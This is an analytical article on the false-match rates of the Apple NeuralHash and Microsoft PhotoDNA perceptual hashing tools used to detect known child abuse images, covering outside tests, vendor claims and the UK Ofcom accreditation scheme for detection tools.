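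Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the estimate to a 2019 report by Farid, who helped to develop PhotoDNA, and found no explanation there of how he derived it. In 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had set requirements for such a tool, with the same number as the highest rate at which it could misclassify an image. The estimate may therefore be a design target that was later reported as a result. Outside tests, covered in the next section, found far more errors.

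### Bursts, unusual libraries and crafted pictures

A per-image error rate, even if measured perfectly, gives the right per-account rate only if errors occur independently across photos. Bursts of similar shots break that assumption, because if one matches wrongly, the others may too.

Take the library of one million photos again, but suppose they come in bursts of ten that always match together. There are now 100,000 independent bursts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, so λ is 0.1. Three bad bursts are enough to reach 30 matches:

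P(X ≥ 3) = 1 − e^(−0.1) · (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²/2) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴

With bursts of ten, the chance of a false alert rises from 1.4 × 10⁻³³ to about one in 6,500. It would be about one in 13 million with bursts of five and about one in 30 with bursts of thirty. At Apple's measured rate of 3 per 100 million, the figure for bursts of ten would fall to 4.5 in a billion, still 4,500 times the advertised limit of one in a trillion.

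These are extreme cases. Few people own a million photos, and outsiders have found that NeuralHash often gives near-identical photos different hashes, so a burst would seldom match as a block. For a library of 10,000 photos in bursts of ten, the chance of wrongly reaching the threshold is about 1.7 in 10 billion at Apple's assumed error rate and well under one in a trillion at its measured rate. But Apple does not mention dependence between photos when it explains how it chose the threshold, and its safety margin covers only a higher error rate. A lower threshold would leave users more exposed, because two matching bursts of ten would be enough to reach a threshold of 12.

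*A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* (2021), also by Lewis, points out that two copies of a photo with the same hash but different identifiers count twice towards the threshold. Apple's protocol doesn't prevent this. Apple's cryptographers planned to handle it elsewhere, so an auditor would have to check that the phone's other software removes duplicates.

Testers could check whether errors are independent without waiting for a false alert. At 3 independent errors per 100 million images, an account with 10,000 photos would have about a 4.5 in 100 million chance of two or more false matches. Among a million such accounts, a tester should expect to find none. Finding even a few would show that errors cluster. This requires testing whole libraries, though, and Apple reported only totals for pooled photos.

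The average rate can also hide differences between users. If all three of Apple's errors came from one kind of picture that made up a thousandth of the test photos, the error rate for that kind would be 30 per million. Someone with a million such pictures would expect 30 false matches and would be more likely than not to reach the threshold, even if every number Apple published was correct. Error rates can vary with the kind of picture, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found when they got no false matches among about 200,000 photos without people but twelve among the same number of celebrity portraits.

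The calculation also assumes that nobody plants crafted images, and no number of trials on ordinary photos sets a limit on that risk.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Even a careful reader who finds no mistake in Apple's reasoning should hesitate to believe in one in a trillion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider experts who put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. What the experts have really estimated, they argue, is the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound. Applied to a false alert F and an argument that may or may not be sound, their formula is

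P(F) = P(F given sound) · P(sound) + P(F given unsound) · P(unsound)

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure of one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Apple's assumptions fail badly for a given account, and that if they do, the account has a one-in-a-million risk of a false alert. The overall risk is then about one in a billion. Among 1.5 billion users, we would expect one or two people to be wrongly flagged, compared with 0.0015 under Apple's figure.

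The result is an illustration, because nobody knows the right inputs. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is hardly pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that between one in a hundred and one in a thousand biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also argue that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise the probability than lower it, because almost any alternative to an estimate close to zero is higher.

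Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Apple's calculation holds up, and the probability theory is standard. The model is the weak part because it assumes that false matches in a person's photo library are independent of one another.

They recommend a second argument that does not depend on the first. Apple's was human review, which protects an innocent person from being reported to NCMEC even if the arithmetic is wrong, but still lets the reviewer, a stranger, see low-resolution copies of the matching photos.

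### How many flagged pictures are innocent

A reviewer cannot use the false positive rate alone to work out what share of flagged items are innocent, because that share also depends on how common illegal items are (the base rate).

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), on voluntary scanning by messaging and email companies, gives a realistic base rate. Microsoft identified as CSAM 0.00027 percent of the items it processed in both 2023 and 2024, or 2.7 per million. If that is the true share, one billion images would include 2,700 illegal ones, and a tool that catches 90 percent of them would flag 2,430. If the tool also wrongly flags one in every million innocent images, it would add about 1,000 more, and 29 percent of the flagged images would be innocent.

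At Apple's measured rate of 3 false matches per 100 million images, the tool would wrongly flag only 30 of a billion innocent images, about 1 percent of its alerts. A classifier that wrongly flagged one innocent image in a thousand would flag about a million of them, and more than 99 percent of its alerts would be false. Apple's match threshold was meant to prevent this, because several false matches in one library are much rarer than a single one.

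LinkedIn published figures that show the same contrast. Between July and December 2021 it processed over 8 million files from the European Union. Its staff reviewed 75 and confirmed 31 as CSAM. The other 44 were 59 percent of the files reviewed but only about 5.5 per million of the files processed. These figures do not give a reliable error rate for hash matching. According to the European Commission's 2023 report under the same title, only 6 of the 31 confirmed files were already known, so something other than a match with a listed image probably led to the other 25 being found.

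Companies' published error ratios need the same care. Google told the Commission that reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items its hash matching flagged in 2023, and 10 of 1,834 in 2024. These ratios, 1.14 and 0.54 percent, are shares of flagged items. Converting them into a false positive rate per image would require the number of innocent images scanned, which Google did not supply. Meta divided the items it restored after appeals by all the items it had acted on and got 0.12 percent for 2024, so it counted an error only when a user appealed and won. The Commission cautioned in its 2023 report that such measures do not necessarily match the statistical definition of a false positive.

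### The experts Apple consulted

Apple published three outside assessments with its plan, by Forsyth, Pinkas and Mihir Bellare, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego. According to a 2021 news report reposted by techyes, Apple commissioned all three. None of the three reviewers says how Apple chose them, whether it paid them, or whether they were free to publish criticism. Readers also cannot tell whether Apple consulted anyone else whose opinion it did not publish.

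Only Forsyth dealt with errors in matching photos. He had worked on computer vision for more than 35 years and had written one of the first programs for detecting nudes in pictures. Apple described the system to him in detail and showed him "experimental and conceptual material" about its performance. Forsyth concluded that the false positive rate was low, that a suitable threshold made the rate of false alerts extremely low, and that Apple would see pictures from innocent libraries "very seldom, if ever".

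He gave no numbers in his two pages, which leave out the size of the test, the kinds of photo in it, the length of the list and the threshold. He does not report running any test himself, and wrote that he was relying on Apple's material and on his own experience and judgement. A reader learns that a competent person saw Apple's evidence and found it convincing. That makes a serious mistake less likely, but it doesn't let anyone recalculate the account figure or find out whether the test photos resembled users' libraries.

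Pinkas wrote that the chance of the system wrongly flagging a fingerprint as being in the database was "crypto-level negligible", comparable to that of guessing an encryption key. This applies only to the encrypted comparison of hashes, so it does not support the trillion figure. If an innocent photo happens to have the same NeuralHash as a listed image, its fingerprint is in the database, and the protocol correctly reports a match. Pinkas nevertheless ended by praising the system for keeping false positives to a minimum, which his analysis of the cryptography could not establish.

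Bellare's *The Apple PSI Protocol* (2021) covers only the cryptography. He wrote that Apple had sought proofs of security for its protocol, and he supplied a second proof in a companion paper, using different methods and quantifying the protocol's security for the key sizes Apple would use. He thought different people should analyse the protocol in different ways because hundreds of millions of people would rely on it. His proof is the kind of independent second argument that Ord and colleagues recommend, and other cryptographers can check it line by line without trusting him or Apple.

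Nobody outside Apple could do the same for the photo tests. Apple could have let Forsyth publish a breakdown of the 100 million photographs by type, the number of hashes on the list and a description of the three false matches. None of this would have exposed an illegal image or helped anyone evade the system. Even better, he could have chosen the test photos himself, preferably whole libraries from volunteers, and reported how often two false matches occurred in the same library.

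## Outside tests of NeuralHash and PhotoDNA

Outsiders could not rerun Apple's photo tests, but they can run new tests on any hash function they have a copy of. They can test two secret functions without the vendors' help because a developer extracted Apple's NeuralHash from the iPhone's operating system and code that computes Microsoft's PhotoDNA leaked.

### NeuralHash leaves the phone

According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found NeuralHash hidden in iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it in Python, so that people could test it with pictures on an ordinary computer. Gizmodo's *Apple's Not Digging Itself Out of This One* reports that the first collision came a couple of hours after the code appeared.

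Apple told the news site Motherboard that the extracted version of NeuralHash was a generic one and not the one it would use for iCloud Photos. It also pointed to the secret second hash on its servers. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reported that Apple called the extracted version out of date.

The first half of this reply was probably true. A retrained network gives pictures different codes, so the pairs that people had posted might not have matched in the final version. But this did not rule out other collisions. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told Motherboard that if collisions existed in this function, he expected them in the one Apple eventually activated, unless Apple changed the design first. Apple dropped the plan without releasing the final version or publishing test results for both, so nobody outside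 the company has been able to compare them. The reply was also hard to reconcile with Apple's promise that researchers could verify the function inside the signed operating system, because Apple was telling people who had just tried to do so that they had examined the wrong version.

The second half addressed crafted matches. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher, thought attackers could do no more than "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple added a filter. But outsiders would still have had to trust the second hash, and it could not correct missed matches.

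Academic work on crafted matches followed within months. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and made a stand-in hash list from 20,580 pictures of dogs. They altered about nine in ten of 10,000 ordinary photographs to match a hash on that list, often with changes that were hard to see. They also found that slight edits could stop a picture from matching, and that a hash reveals some information about what its picture shows. They concluded that this type of hashing was generally not ready for scanning on people's devices. The matches came from deliberately altered pictures, so the results don't give a rate for accidental matches.

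### What happens with faces

NeuralHash's network reduces a picture to 128 numbers, and a fixed table of weights turns those into 96 bits. Each bit records which side of a dividing plane the picture falls on. If the bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, two different pictures would share a hash by accident about once in 8 × 10²⁸ pairs. A tester would have to hash roughly 2⁴⁸ pictures, or 280 trillion, before expecting an accidental collision.

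Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel checked whether the bits behave like that. They extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone running iOS 16.2 and ran it on 202,599 portraits from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and on an equally large set of pictures without people. They also made four blurred versions of the portraits, because people who share CSAM may blur faces to hide the abusers.

In samples of 30,000 pictures without people, each bit came out as 1 between 35 and 65 percent of the time, as it should. For unblurred portraits, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and for heavily blurred portraits 61 did. Among portraits, 14 percent of bit pairs also agreed or disagreed noticeably more often than expected by chance, against 0.2 percent for pictures without people. This is roughly what one would expect from a network that groups pictures by appearance, because portraits look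 alike and so get similar codes.

The researchers then searched each set for pictures that shared a hash and judged by eye whether they were really different. When they could not decide, they did not count the match as an error. The last column below is for a newer version of the function, discussed again later.

| Pictures | False matches, iOS 16.2 version | Missed matches | False matches, newer Mac version |
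|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | not reported | 0 |
| Faces, unblurred | 12 | 64.7% | 12 |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | 65.9% | 50 |
| Faces, only the face blurred | 6 | 77.3% | 90 |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | 57.9% | over 500 |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | 47.3% | over 1,000 |

The first false match among the unblurred portraits appeared after about 70,000 pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measure the function's weakness on faces by calculating how long an ideal hash would be if it collided equally often. The 202,599 portraits form about 20.5 billion pairs, and twelve of them collided. That is one in 1.7 billion, the rate expected from an ideal hash of 30.7 bits, although the function's output is 96 bits long. With heavy blur, the equivalent length drops to 26 bits.

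They describe their work as the first to find exact collisions between unmodified pictures, but Roboflow had reported two such pairs in August 2021 in ImageNet, a research collection of varied photographs. If Roboflow searched all of the standard edition, which has about 1.4 million pictures, the rate would be about 2 in a trillion possible pairs, some 300 times lower than among portraits. The new and more useful finding is therefore how much the rate depends on what the pictures show.

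Finding no errors in 20.5 billion pairs of pictures without people is weaker evidence than it may seem. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 in 10 billion pairs, only four times lower than the rate for faces. Apple's own test of 100 million photographs, if it can be trusted, is much stronger evidence about ordinary pictures.

The rate of missed matches looks worse. CelebA contains at least 4,629 duplicates and near-duplicates that ought to share a hash, and NeuralHash missed 47 to 77 percent of them, depending on the blur. (The published counts and formula give 50 to 78 percent, a difference too small to matter.) If altered copies of listed pictures were missed as often as the unblurred portraits, a person would need to have about 85 of them before Apple could expect to see 30 matches.

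That criticism of NeuralHash is probably too harsh. The examples of near-duplicates include separate photographs of one person in almost the same pose, and it is not obviously a mistake for a tool that finds known pictures to treat those as different. By the standard of Ofcom's hamburger example, matching two of them would be an error.

### PhotoDNA, secret and leaked

PhotoDNA is much older than NeuralHash and far more widely used. Microsoft (2009) announced it in December of that year as a signature for photographs, "like a fingerprint", and licensed it free to NCMEC. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Farid (2019) said that by 2018 PhotoDNA was responsible for more than 95 percent of the nearly 18 million reports that NCMEC received.

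Farid told the student newspaper The Dartmouth that Microsoft kept PhotoDNA's underlying technology "as confidential as possible" for fear of evasion (*Facebook chooses Farid's photo recognition tool*, 2011).

Microsoft has never published the PhotoDNA algorithm, but leaked code lets anyone compute a PhotoDNA hash without knowing how the algorithm works, which is enough for a black-box test. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives the first published mathematical description of a function whose outputs agree with PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images.

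A PhotoDNA hash has 1,152 bits. Microsoft does not disclose how it measures the distance between two hashes or which similarity threshold it uses, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took their thresholds from earlier outside research. In 2023, Martin Steinebach recommended treating two hashes as a match when the distance between them is below a threshold of 150 to 175, measured in the same way as the distance d between the welder and the sunflower. He reported no false matches below 200 and found more than 99 percent of true matches. The related article *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* covers only normal use, not attacks, on the grounds that avoiding false positives is the main difficulty in monitoring large amounts of data.

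The results for portraits were less reassuring. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found pictures of two different people whose PhotoDNA hashes were only 144 apart. At a threshold of 150, that was the only false match, and PhotoDNA missed 24.1 percent of the near-duplicates. At 175, there were 32 false matches and it missed 17.8 percent. They reported these results because a second distance measure, which other researchers had recommended, performed worse. They stopped testing higher thresholds because false matches increased so quickly above 225.

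Steinebach's test may have included fewer portraits, which would explain much of the gap. Still, two competent outside tests of the same function led to different conclusions about whether a threshold of 175 was safe.

### One in 50 billion of what?

The 2008 requirement set a limit of one in 50 billion on how often a tool could "misclassify an image", so this is a rate per image. The figure has since appeared in several forms.

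In 2011 Farid told The Dartmouth that Microsoft had scanned a billion images without a false positive. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate was below 3 per billion images, a limit 150 times higher than one in 50 billion. His 2019 testimony, from which the European Commission's later estimate derives, gives the one-in-50-billion rate without saying whether it is per image or per image-hash pair. He compared it with a Facebook classifier that told broccoli from marijuana with 91 percent accuracy, and concluded that AI would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude. But the classifier's error rate is per image, so if PhotoDNA's is per pair, the two cannot be compared without knowing the length of the hash list.

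By 2021, Hany Farid does seem to have been describing PhotoDNA's error rate per pair of images compared. He told Fairbrother (2021) on the *Safeguarding Podcast* that the tool's hashes were distinct to about one in 50 billion, and explained that this was to make sure it does not misidentify two images. His overview of perceptual hashing from the same year also describes a false positive as wrongly matching two images. Earlier in the interview he had agreed that the 2008 criteria "were set up to fail" and that any one of them would be impossible to meet even now, though he appears to have been talking about software that recognises new abuse images. ICMEC, the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, put the likelihood of a false positive at 1 in 10 billion. The two figures differ by a factor of five, which suggests that they don't come from the same test.

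The verdict changes when the portrait results and the claim are compared in the same unit. The table gives both, with each reading of the claim shown separately, as a rate per pair and as a rate per image checked against a list of one million hashes.

| | False matches found | Per pair | Per image, list of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical hashes | 12 | 58 in 100 billion | 58 in 100,000 |
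| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | 5 in 100 billion | 5 in 100,000 |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | 156 in 100 billion | 156 in 100,000 |
| "1 in 50 billion", read per pair | | 2 in 100 billion | 2 in 100,000 |
| "1 in 50 billion", read per image | | 2 in 10¹⁷ | 2 in 100 billion |

If the claimed rate of one in 50 billion applies to each pair compared, the stricter test does not refute it. At that rate, a tester comparing 20.5 billion pairs would have a 34 percent chance of finding at least one false match, so finding one is weak evidence against the claim. The results at a threshold of 175 contradict the claim, because the expected number of false matches is 0.4 and the researchers found 32.

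The 2008 requirement is worded per image, and on that reading the claim fails by a factor of more than two million even at the stricter threshold. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read it this way when they conclude that PhotoDNA misses its target by many orders of magnitude. Their headline rates, from one in a thousand to more than one in ten, are harder to apply to a scanner. They give the share of images in a collection that collide with any other image in it, and this share grows with the collection. For PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150, it rises from 0.005 percent of a million images to 0.51 percent of 100 million. A scanner compares each photo only with the list, so the relevant number is the list's length, and NCMEC's list has far fewer than 100 million entries.

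They also call Meta's published rate of 0.12 percent consistent with their estimates, but Meta's rate is a share of the items it had acted on, so the agreement is a coincidence.

Evidence from real use suggests a lower rate of false matches. Farid told Fairbrother that the list had 12 hashes when the software was first tested and had since grown to 80,000. At the portrait rate for a threshold of 150, checking a billion images against 80,000 hashes would produce about 3,900 false matches, but Farid reported none. With 12 hashes, the expected number would be 0.6, so finding none would be unsurprising. Nobody has said how long the list was in 2011. Either it was short, Microsoft's threshold is stricter than 150, or the pictures people put online collide far less often than celebrity portraits do. An auditor who knew the threshold and the length of the list could tell which explanation is right.

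### From faces to accounts

Apple's promise concerned accounts, so comparing the NeuralHash result with it requires applying the match threshold. If the list contained one million images as similar to one another as CelebA's portraits are, and every photo in the user's library were a portrait of that kind, each photo would have about a 5.8 in 10,000 chance of a false match. A library of 10,000 photos would have about 6 false matches on average, and one of 20,000 would have between 11 and 12.

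Under the Poisson formula used earlier, with a threshold of 30, the smaller library has about a 1.4 in a trillion chance of being flagged, almost exactly what Apple promised. The larger library's chance is about 5.5 in a million. Doubling the number of photos raises the risk four million times because it brings the expected number of false matches much closer to the threshold. A school photographer with 50,000 portraits would expect 29 false matches and have a nearly even chance of passing the threshold.

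These numbers are uncertain even if the assumption holds. Twelve is a small count, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 21. For the library of 20,000 portraits, the result could then range from 3 in a trillion to nearly 3 in a hundred.

The assumption is very strong because it gives each photo a false match rate about 20,000 times the one Apple measured on its 100 million photographs. If only one photo in ten were a portrait and the others never matched, the library of 20,000 would have 1.2 false matches on average, and its chance of being flagged would fall to about one in 10³¹. The result depends as much on the images in the list. Abuse images often contain faces, but nobody has shown that they resemble studio and red-carpet portraits closely enough to collide with them. The calculation shows which customers Apple's promise might have failed, and that Apple's average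 over pooled photographs would not have revealed them, but it doesn't show that the promise was false.

In the 2021 interview, Farid had called the threshold of 30 matches "preposterously high" and suggested human review after one match, or perhaps two. He said he had no inside knowledge and guessed that NeuralHash's false-match rate was between one in a billion and one in a hundred billion. He also said that nobody should use a tool with an error rate of one in a thousand.

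The portrait result of one false match in 1.7 billion pairs is within the range he guessed. Against a list of a million similar images, that becomes one in 1,700 photos, close to the rate he considered unusable. His proposal is reasonable at Apple's measured rate. If 1.5 billion users each had 10,000 photos and errors were independent, about 450,000 innocent accounts would have at least one false match, but only about 70 would have at least two. At the portrait rate, 98 percent of accounts that size would have at least two, so reviewers would see pictures from nearly all of them.

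### Limits of the 2026 study, and the vendors' replies

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. CelebA consists mainly of frontal portraits of celebrities, more than 70 percent of them white, so it provides little evidence about family snapshots or faces the collection underrepresents. They asked organisations that hold real CSAM to help with a test, but none had agreed when they submitted the paper. They accept that error rates on real material may be somewhat lower.

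The researchers counted only identical hashes as NeuralHash matches. They write that Apple's documents also allow near matches, which would reduce misses and add false positives. However, the protocol Apple published requires identical hashes, so the test fits the design Apple described. The unknown threshold for PhotoDNA is a more serious problem. If Microsoft sets it below 144, the test found no false matches, and the miss rate must be at least 24.1 percent. If it is near 175, there were dozens of false matches. Microsoft could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the threshold, which would help evaders only a little now that leaked code lets them measure distances themselves.

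Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) posted a first version of their work in November 2024 and notified Apple and Microsoft of their findings. Apple told them that it had reproduced every result, acknowledged the problems and was looking into solutions. This is unusually good confirmation for an outside test of a secret function, but it covers only the measurements on portraits. It doesn't show how well the version Apple had planned for iCloud would have worked on the real list. Microsoft began what the researchers call constructive discussions about fixing the shortcomings. Farid made his remarks years before the study.

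### A new NeuralHash without an announcement

While testing, the researchers noticed that the NeuralHash files on Macs had changed. They date the change to the end of 2023 in one place and early 2024 in another. The new network stores its numbers at half the previous precision and was also trained at that precision. Apple had cancelled its scanning plan a year earlier, and it has explained neither the change nor what NeuralHash is now for. The tests give no evidence of a hidden purpose, though an unexplained function on every device invites suspicion of one.

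Nobody had reverse-engineered the new network when the paper appeared, but the researchers could still run it on a Mac as a black box, so they repeated the search for false matches. The table above gives the results. The number of false matches stayed at 12 for unblurred portraits, but rose from 12 to 50 for lightly blurred ones and from 6 to 90 for portraits with only the face blurred. After a routine software update, the earlier measurements were therefore wrong for blurred portraits. In a working system, Apple would also have needed a recomputed hash list.

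Outsiders caught this change because the files are on people's own machines. PhotoDNA runs on companies' servers, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that its developers update it continually, so a test of leaked code could describe a version no longer in use. The two researchers state that their results hold for the PhotoDNA now in service, but they do not explain how they know, and a reader without contacts at Microsoft cannot check.

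## The United Kingdom's accreditation scheme for detection tools

Outsiders can test a secret hash function only if they get hold of a copy, as they did with NeuralHash and PhotoDNA. The United Kingdom is building a scheme under the Online Safety Act 2023 that instead requires evidence from developers. Developers who want the communications regulator, Ofcom, to be able to order companies to use their detection tools must first submit evidence that the tools are accurate. Ofcom, or an assessor it appoints, then grades the evidence.

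### What Ofcom can order

Section 121 of the Act lets Ofcom send a company a Technology Notice ordering it to use "accredited technology" against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. CSEA covers CSAM and related offences such as arranging abuse. A notice about terrorism can cover only what users post publicly, but one about CSEA can also cover private messages. Ofcom has no other way to get private messages scanned, because the Act forbids it from recommending automated analysis of private content in its ordinary codes of practice. Since March 2025 those codes have recommended that certain services match publicly shared images against lists of known CSAM.

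A company that receives a notice must also make any changes to its service that the technology needs to work effectively. For an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, that could mean matching on users' phones. Ofcom has taken no view on whether suitable tools for encrypted services exist, but it has declined to rule out accrediting them. It can also order a company to use its best endeavours to develop or find a CSEA tool that meets the same standards.

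Before sending a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the company and give it a chance to respond. Ofcom must then conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate, after considering free expression, privacy law, journalists' sources and whether less intrusive measures would greatly reduce the illegal content. A notice can stay in force for up to three years.

Accreditation is a separate safeguard, intended to reduce the risk that a tool that a service is ordered to use wrongly flags legal content. It is voluntary for developers. Accreditation only makes a tool eligible for use in a notice, and Ofcom stresses that it does not approve or endorse accredited tools.

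### From consultation to published standards

The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology sets the minimum standards of accuracy, after advice from Ofcom. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) on that advice ran from 16 December 2024 to 10 March 2025. Ofcom was considering either an audit of documents that developers supply, or the same audit followed by independent performance testing. Ofcom or an outside assessor would test the tools that passed the audit, using data of its own choosing.

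From April to August 2025, the consultancy PUBLIC studied for Ofcom how an accreditation scheme could work and what it would cost. In February 2026 Ofcom told Parliament that it had issued no notices, because the standards did not yet exist, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*. On 8 May Ofcom advised the government to adopt the audit alone. It had rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

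The rules and thresholds below are those in Ofcom's draft of 8 May, and the Secretary of State was free to depart from Ofcom's advice.

Even with the standards published, a tool must be accredited before a notice can require its use. In Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), PUBLIC estimated that setting up the scheme would take 6 to 14 months and that accrediting a tool would take another 4 to 9. On those estimates, if Ofcom started when the standards came out, the first tool would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028.

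### How the audit works

Ofcom's draft has four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. It divides them into 16 objectives. The developer answers several questions on each objective and supplies documents as evidence. Ofcom has not finalised the questions but has published 63 examples. An assessor gives an answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or appears misleading.

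The score for an objective is the share of available points that the developer earned:

score = 100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions)

The score for a principle uses the same formula, applied to all the questions under that principle. The overall score combines the four principle scores:

overall = 0.3 × T + 0.3 × F + 0.3 × R + 0.1 × M

T, F, R and M stand for technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. To pass, a tool must score at least 80 on the "performance metrics" objective, at least 40 on every other objective, at least 60 on each principle and at least 60 overall.

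Suppose Ofcom uses its illustrative questions to assess a hypothetical tool that compares images with a hash list. Five of the questions cover the performance metrics principle. The tool gets 1 point for the first, because its developer tested it only internally and on limited data, and 5 points for each of the other four. Its total is 21 out of 25, or 84%, which is enough for that principle. The table gives hypothetical grades for all four principles.

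| Principle | Questions | Graded 5 | Graded 1 | Points | Score | Lowest objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 15 | 8 | 7 | 47 of 75 | 62.7 | 46.7 |
| Fairness | 10 | 5 | 5 | 30 of 50 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| Robustness | 20 | 11 | 9 | 64 of 100 | 64.0 | 46.7 |
| Maintainability | 18 | 10 | 8 | 58 of 90 | 64.4 | 46.7 |

The tool passes with an overall score of 62.4, although 29 of its 63 answers had notable limitations. A developer can reach exactly 60 by earning full marks on half the questions and 1 point on each of the rest. The weak answers can be on important matters. In the example, the tool's lowest robustness score is for the objective on threats, where it earned 1 point for its defence against deliberately manipulated inputs. In Ofcom's marking guide, that grade means minimal evidence that the defence works.

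The weights of 30, 30, 30 and 10 cannot affect whether a tool passes. They add up to 100 percent, so a tool that scores at least 60 on every principle always scores at least 60 overall. If one fairness answer in the example dropped from 5 points to 1, the fairness score would fall to 52 and the tool would fail, even though its overall score would still be just above 60. The weights would matter only if Ofcom ranked the tools that passed, or if the Secretary of State removed the threshold for each principle.

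The threshold of 80 is much more demanding. With five questions, a tool needs full marks on at least four, because three fives and two ones come to 68. For full marks on the first question, Ofcom expects someone independent to have verified the results. It also mentions independent evaluations in its guide to full marks on the second, which concerns unusual cases where errors are more common. If assessors keep to this wording, a developer with no outside evaluation should therefore fail. This is the strongest protection in the draft, but the developer would arrange the evaluation and Ofcom would see only the report.

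The scoring rules would also let a tool pass with a zero on one answer, even if the assessor gave the zero because the answer appeared misleading, since four fives and a zero make exactly 80. That answer could be the one on overall performance, where the developer has to report the false positive rate. An assessor might well still refuse to accredit such a tool, because the objective calls for a comprehensive evaluation against the false positive rate.

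Developers who built a tool without access to the data can also ask to exclude some questions from the score. They must convince Ofcom that they had no access, explain why they can't provide evidence and describe what they did to find some. The rule is reasonable because most companies are not allowed to hold CSAM, but it applies to the questions an outsider would most want answered about a classifier: whether it is biased and whether it agrees with expert human judgement.

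### A false positive rate without a maximum

Ofcom requires only one metric, the false positive rate, and its draft sets no maximum for it. Suppose one tool wrongly flags one innocent image in a thousand and another flags one in 100 million. On a billion innocent images, the first would raise a million false alerts and the second ten, yet both could earn full marks if their developers tested and documented them equally well. Ofcom requires developers to have decided from their test results that their tools are suitable for use, but it leaves that decision to them.

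There is a case for not setting a maximum false positive rate, because the scheme has to cover hash functions for known images, classifiers for new ones, and tools that look for terrorist propaganda in text. A single limit would be either too loose to matter for the hash functions or too strict for the text tools to meet. Ofcom also points out that at the accreditation stage nobody knows which service will use a tool, and the number of false alerts depends on how much innocent content that service carries. It expects to consider the false positive rate again when it decides whether to send a notice. But Ofcom plans to sort tools into categories as it assesses them, so it could have set a maximum for each category.

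A limit would also need a unit, which Ofcom's definition does not specify. A developer who counted pairs of images could therefore report a far lower rate than one who counted images. Ofcom lists the rate of missed matches among other relevant metrics but does not make it mandatory, and the developer has to show only that the tool can detect the content.

### Why Ofcom left out independent testing

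In its May advice, Ofcom gave cost and complexity as reasons for not recommending independent testing. It feared that a harder process would deter developers from applying, and it can't order a company to use any tool until at least one has passed. It wanted standards "no higher than is necessary". PUBLIC had estimated the costs after 24 interviews and seven survey responses:

| | First year | Each later year |
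|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
| Audit with independent testing | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Testing makes the first year about five times as expensive at both ends of the range and roughly doubles the later costs. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants per accreditation period and found that the number hardly affected costs other than staffing. The cost ranges are wide and come from few responses, but even the highest figure is modest for checking a tool that the state may order a company to run on private messages.

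The legal obstacle is harder to overcome with money. To measure how often a tool misses CSAM, testers need real CSAM. The law now allows access in defined cases, but few organisations may handle it. PUBLIC considered three ways for Ofcom to run the tests: paying another body to do it, letting developers connect their tools remotely, or running every tool itself in a closed environment. For CSEA, it thought a tightly controlled environment was probably necessary. Its interviewees preferred machines on the tester's own premises to cloud storage, and some wanted everything kept in the United Kingdom. In the annexes to its 2024 consultation, Ofcom had also considered how to avoid test data that developers might already have used to build their tools.

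The legal obstacle does not apply to measuring false positives, because testers can use innocent pictures. For a hash-matching tool they would also need the hash list, but not the images behind it. If three million independent innocent images produced no false match, the rule of three would put the rate below about one per million. PUBLIC treated innocent data separately and expected it to allow cheaper, more flexible arrangements. Such a test would cost money and would not measure missed matches, but it would check the one figure that every developer has to report.

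Ofcom could also have asked developers to run a standard test themselves. The National Crime Agency (NCA) suggested test data with a stated ratio of innocent to illegal content, and thought using the same data, including real CSAM, for every tool could build trust. It also asked who would supply and store such data legally. Videntifier, which sells hash-matching software, wanted Ofcom to make vendors report results on named industry databases or give them a standard one.

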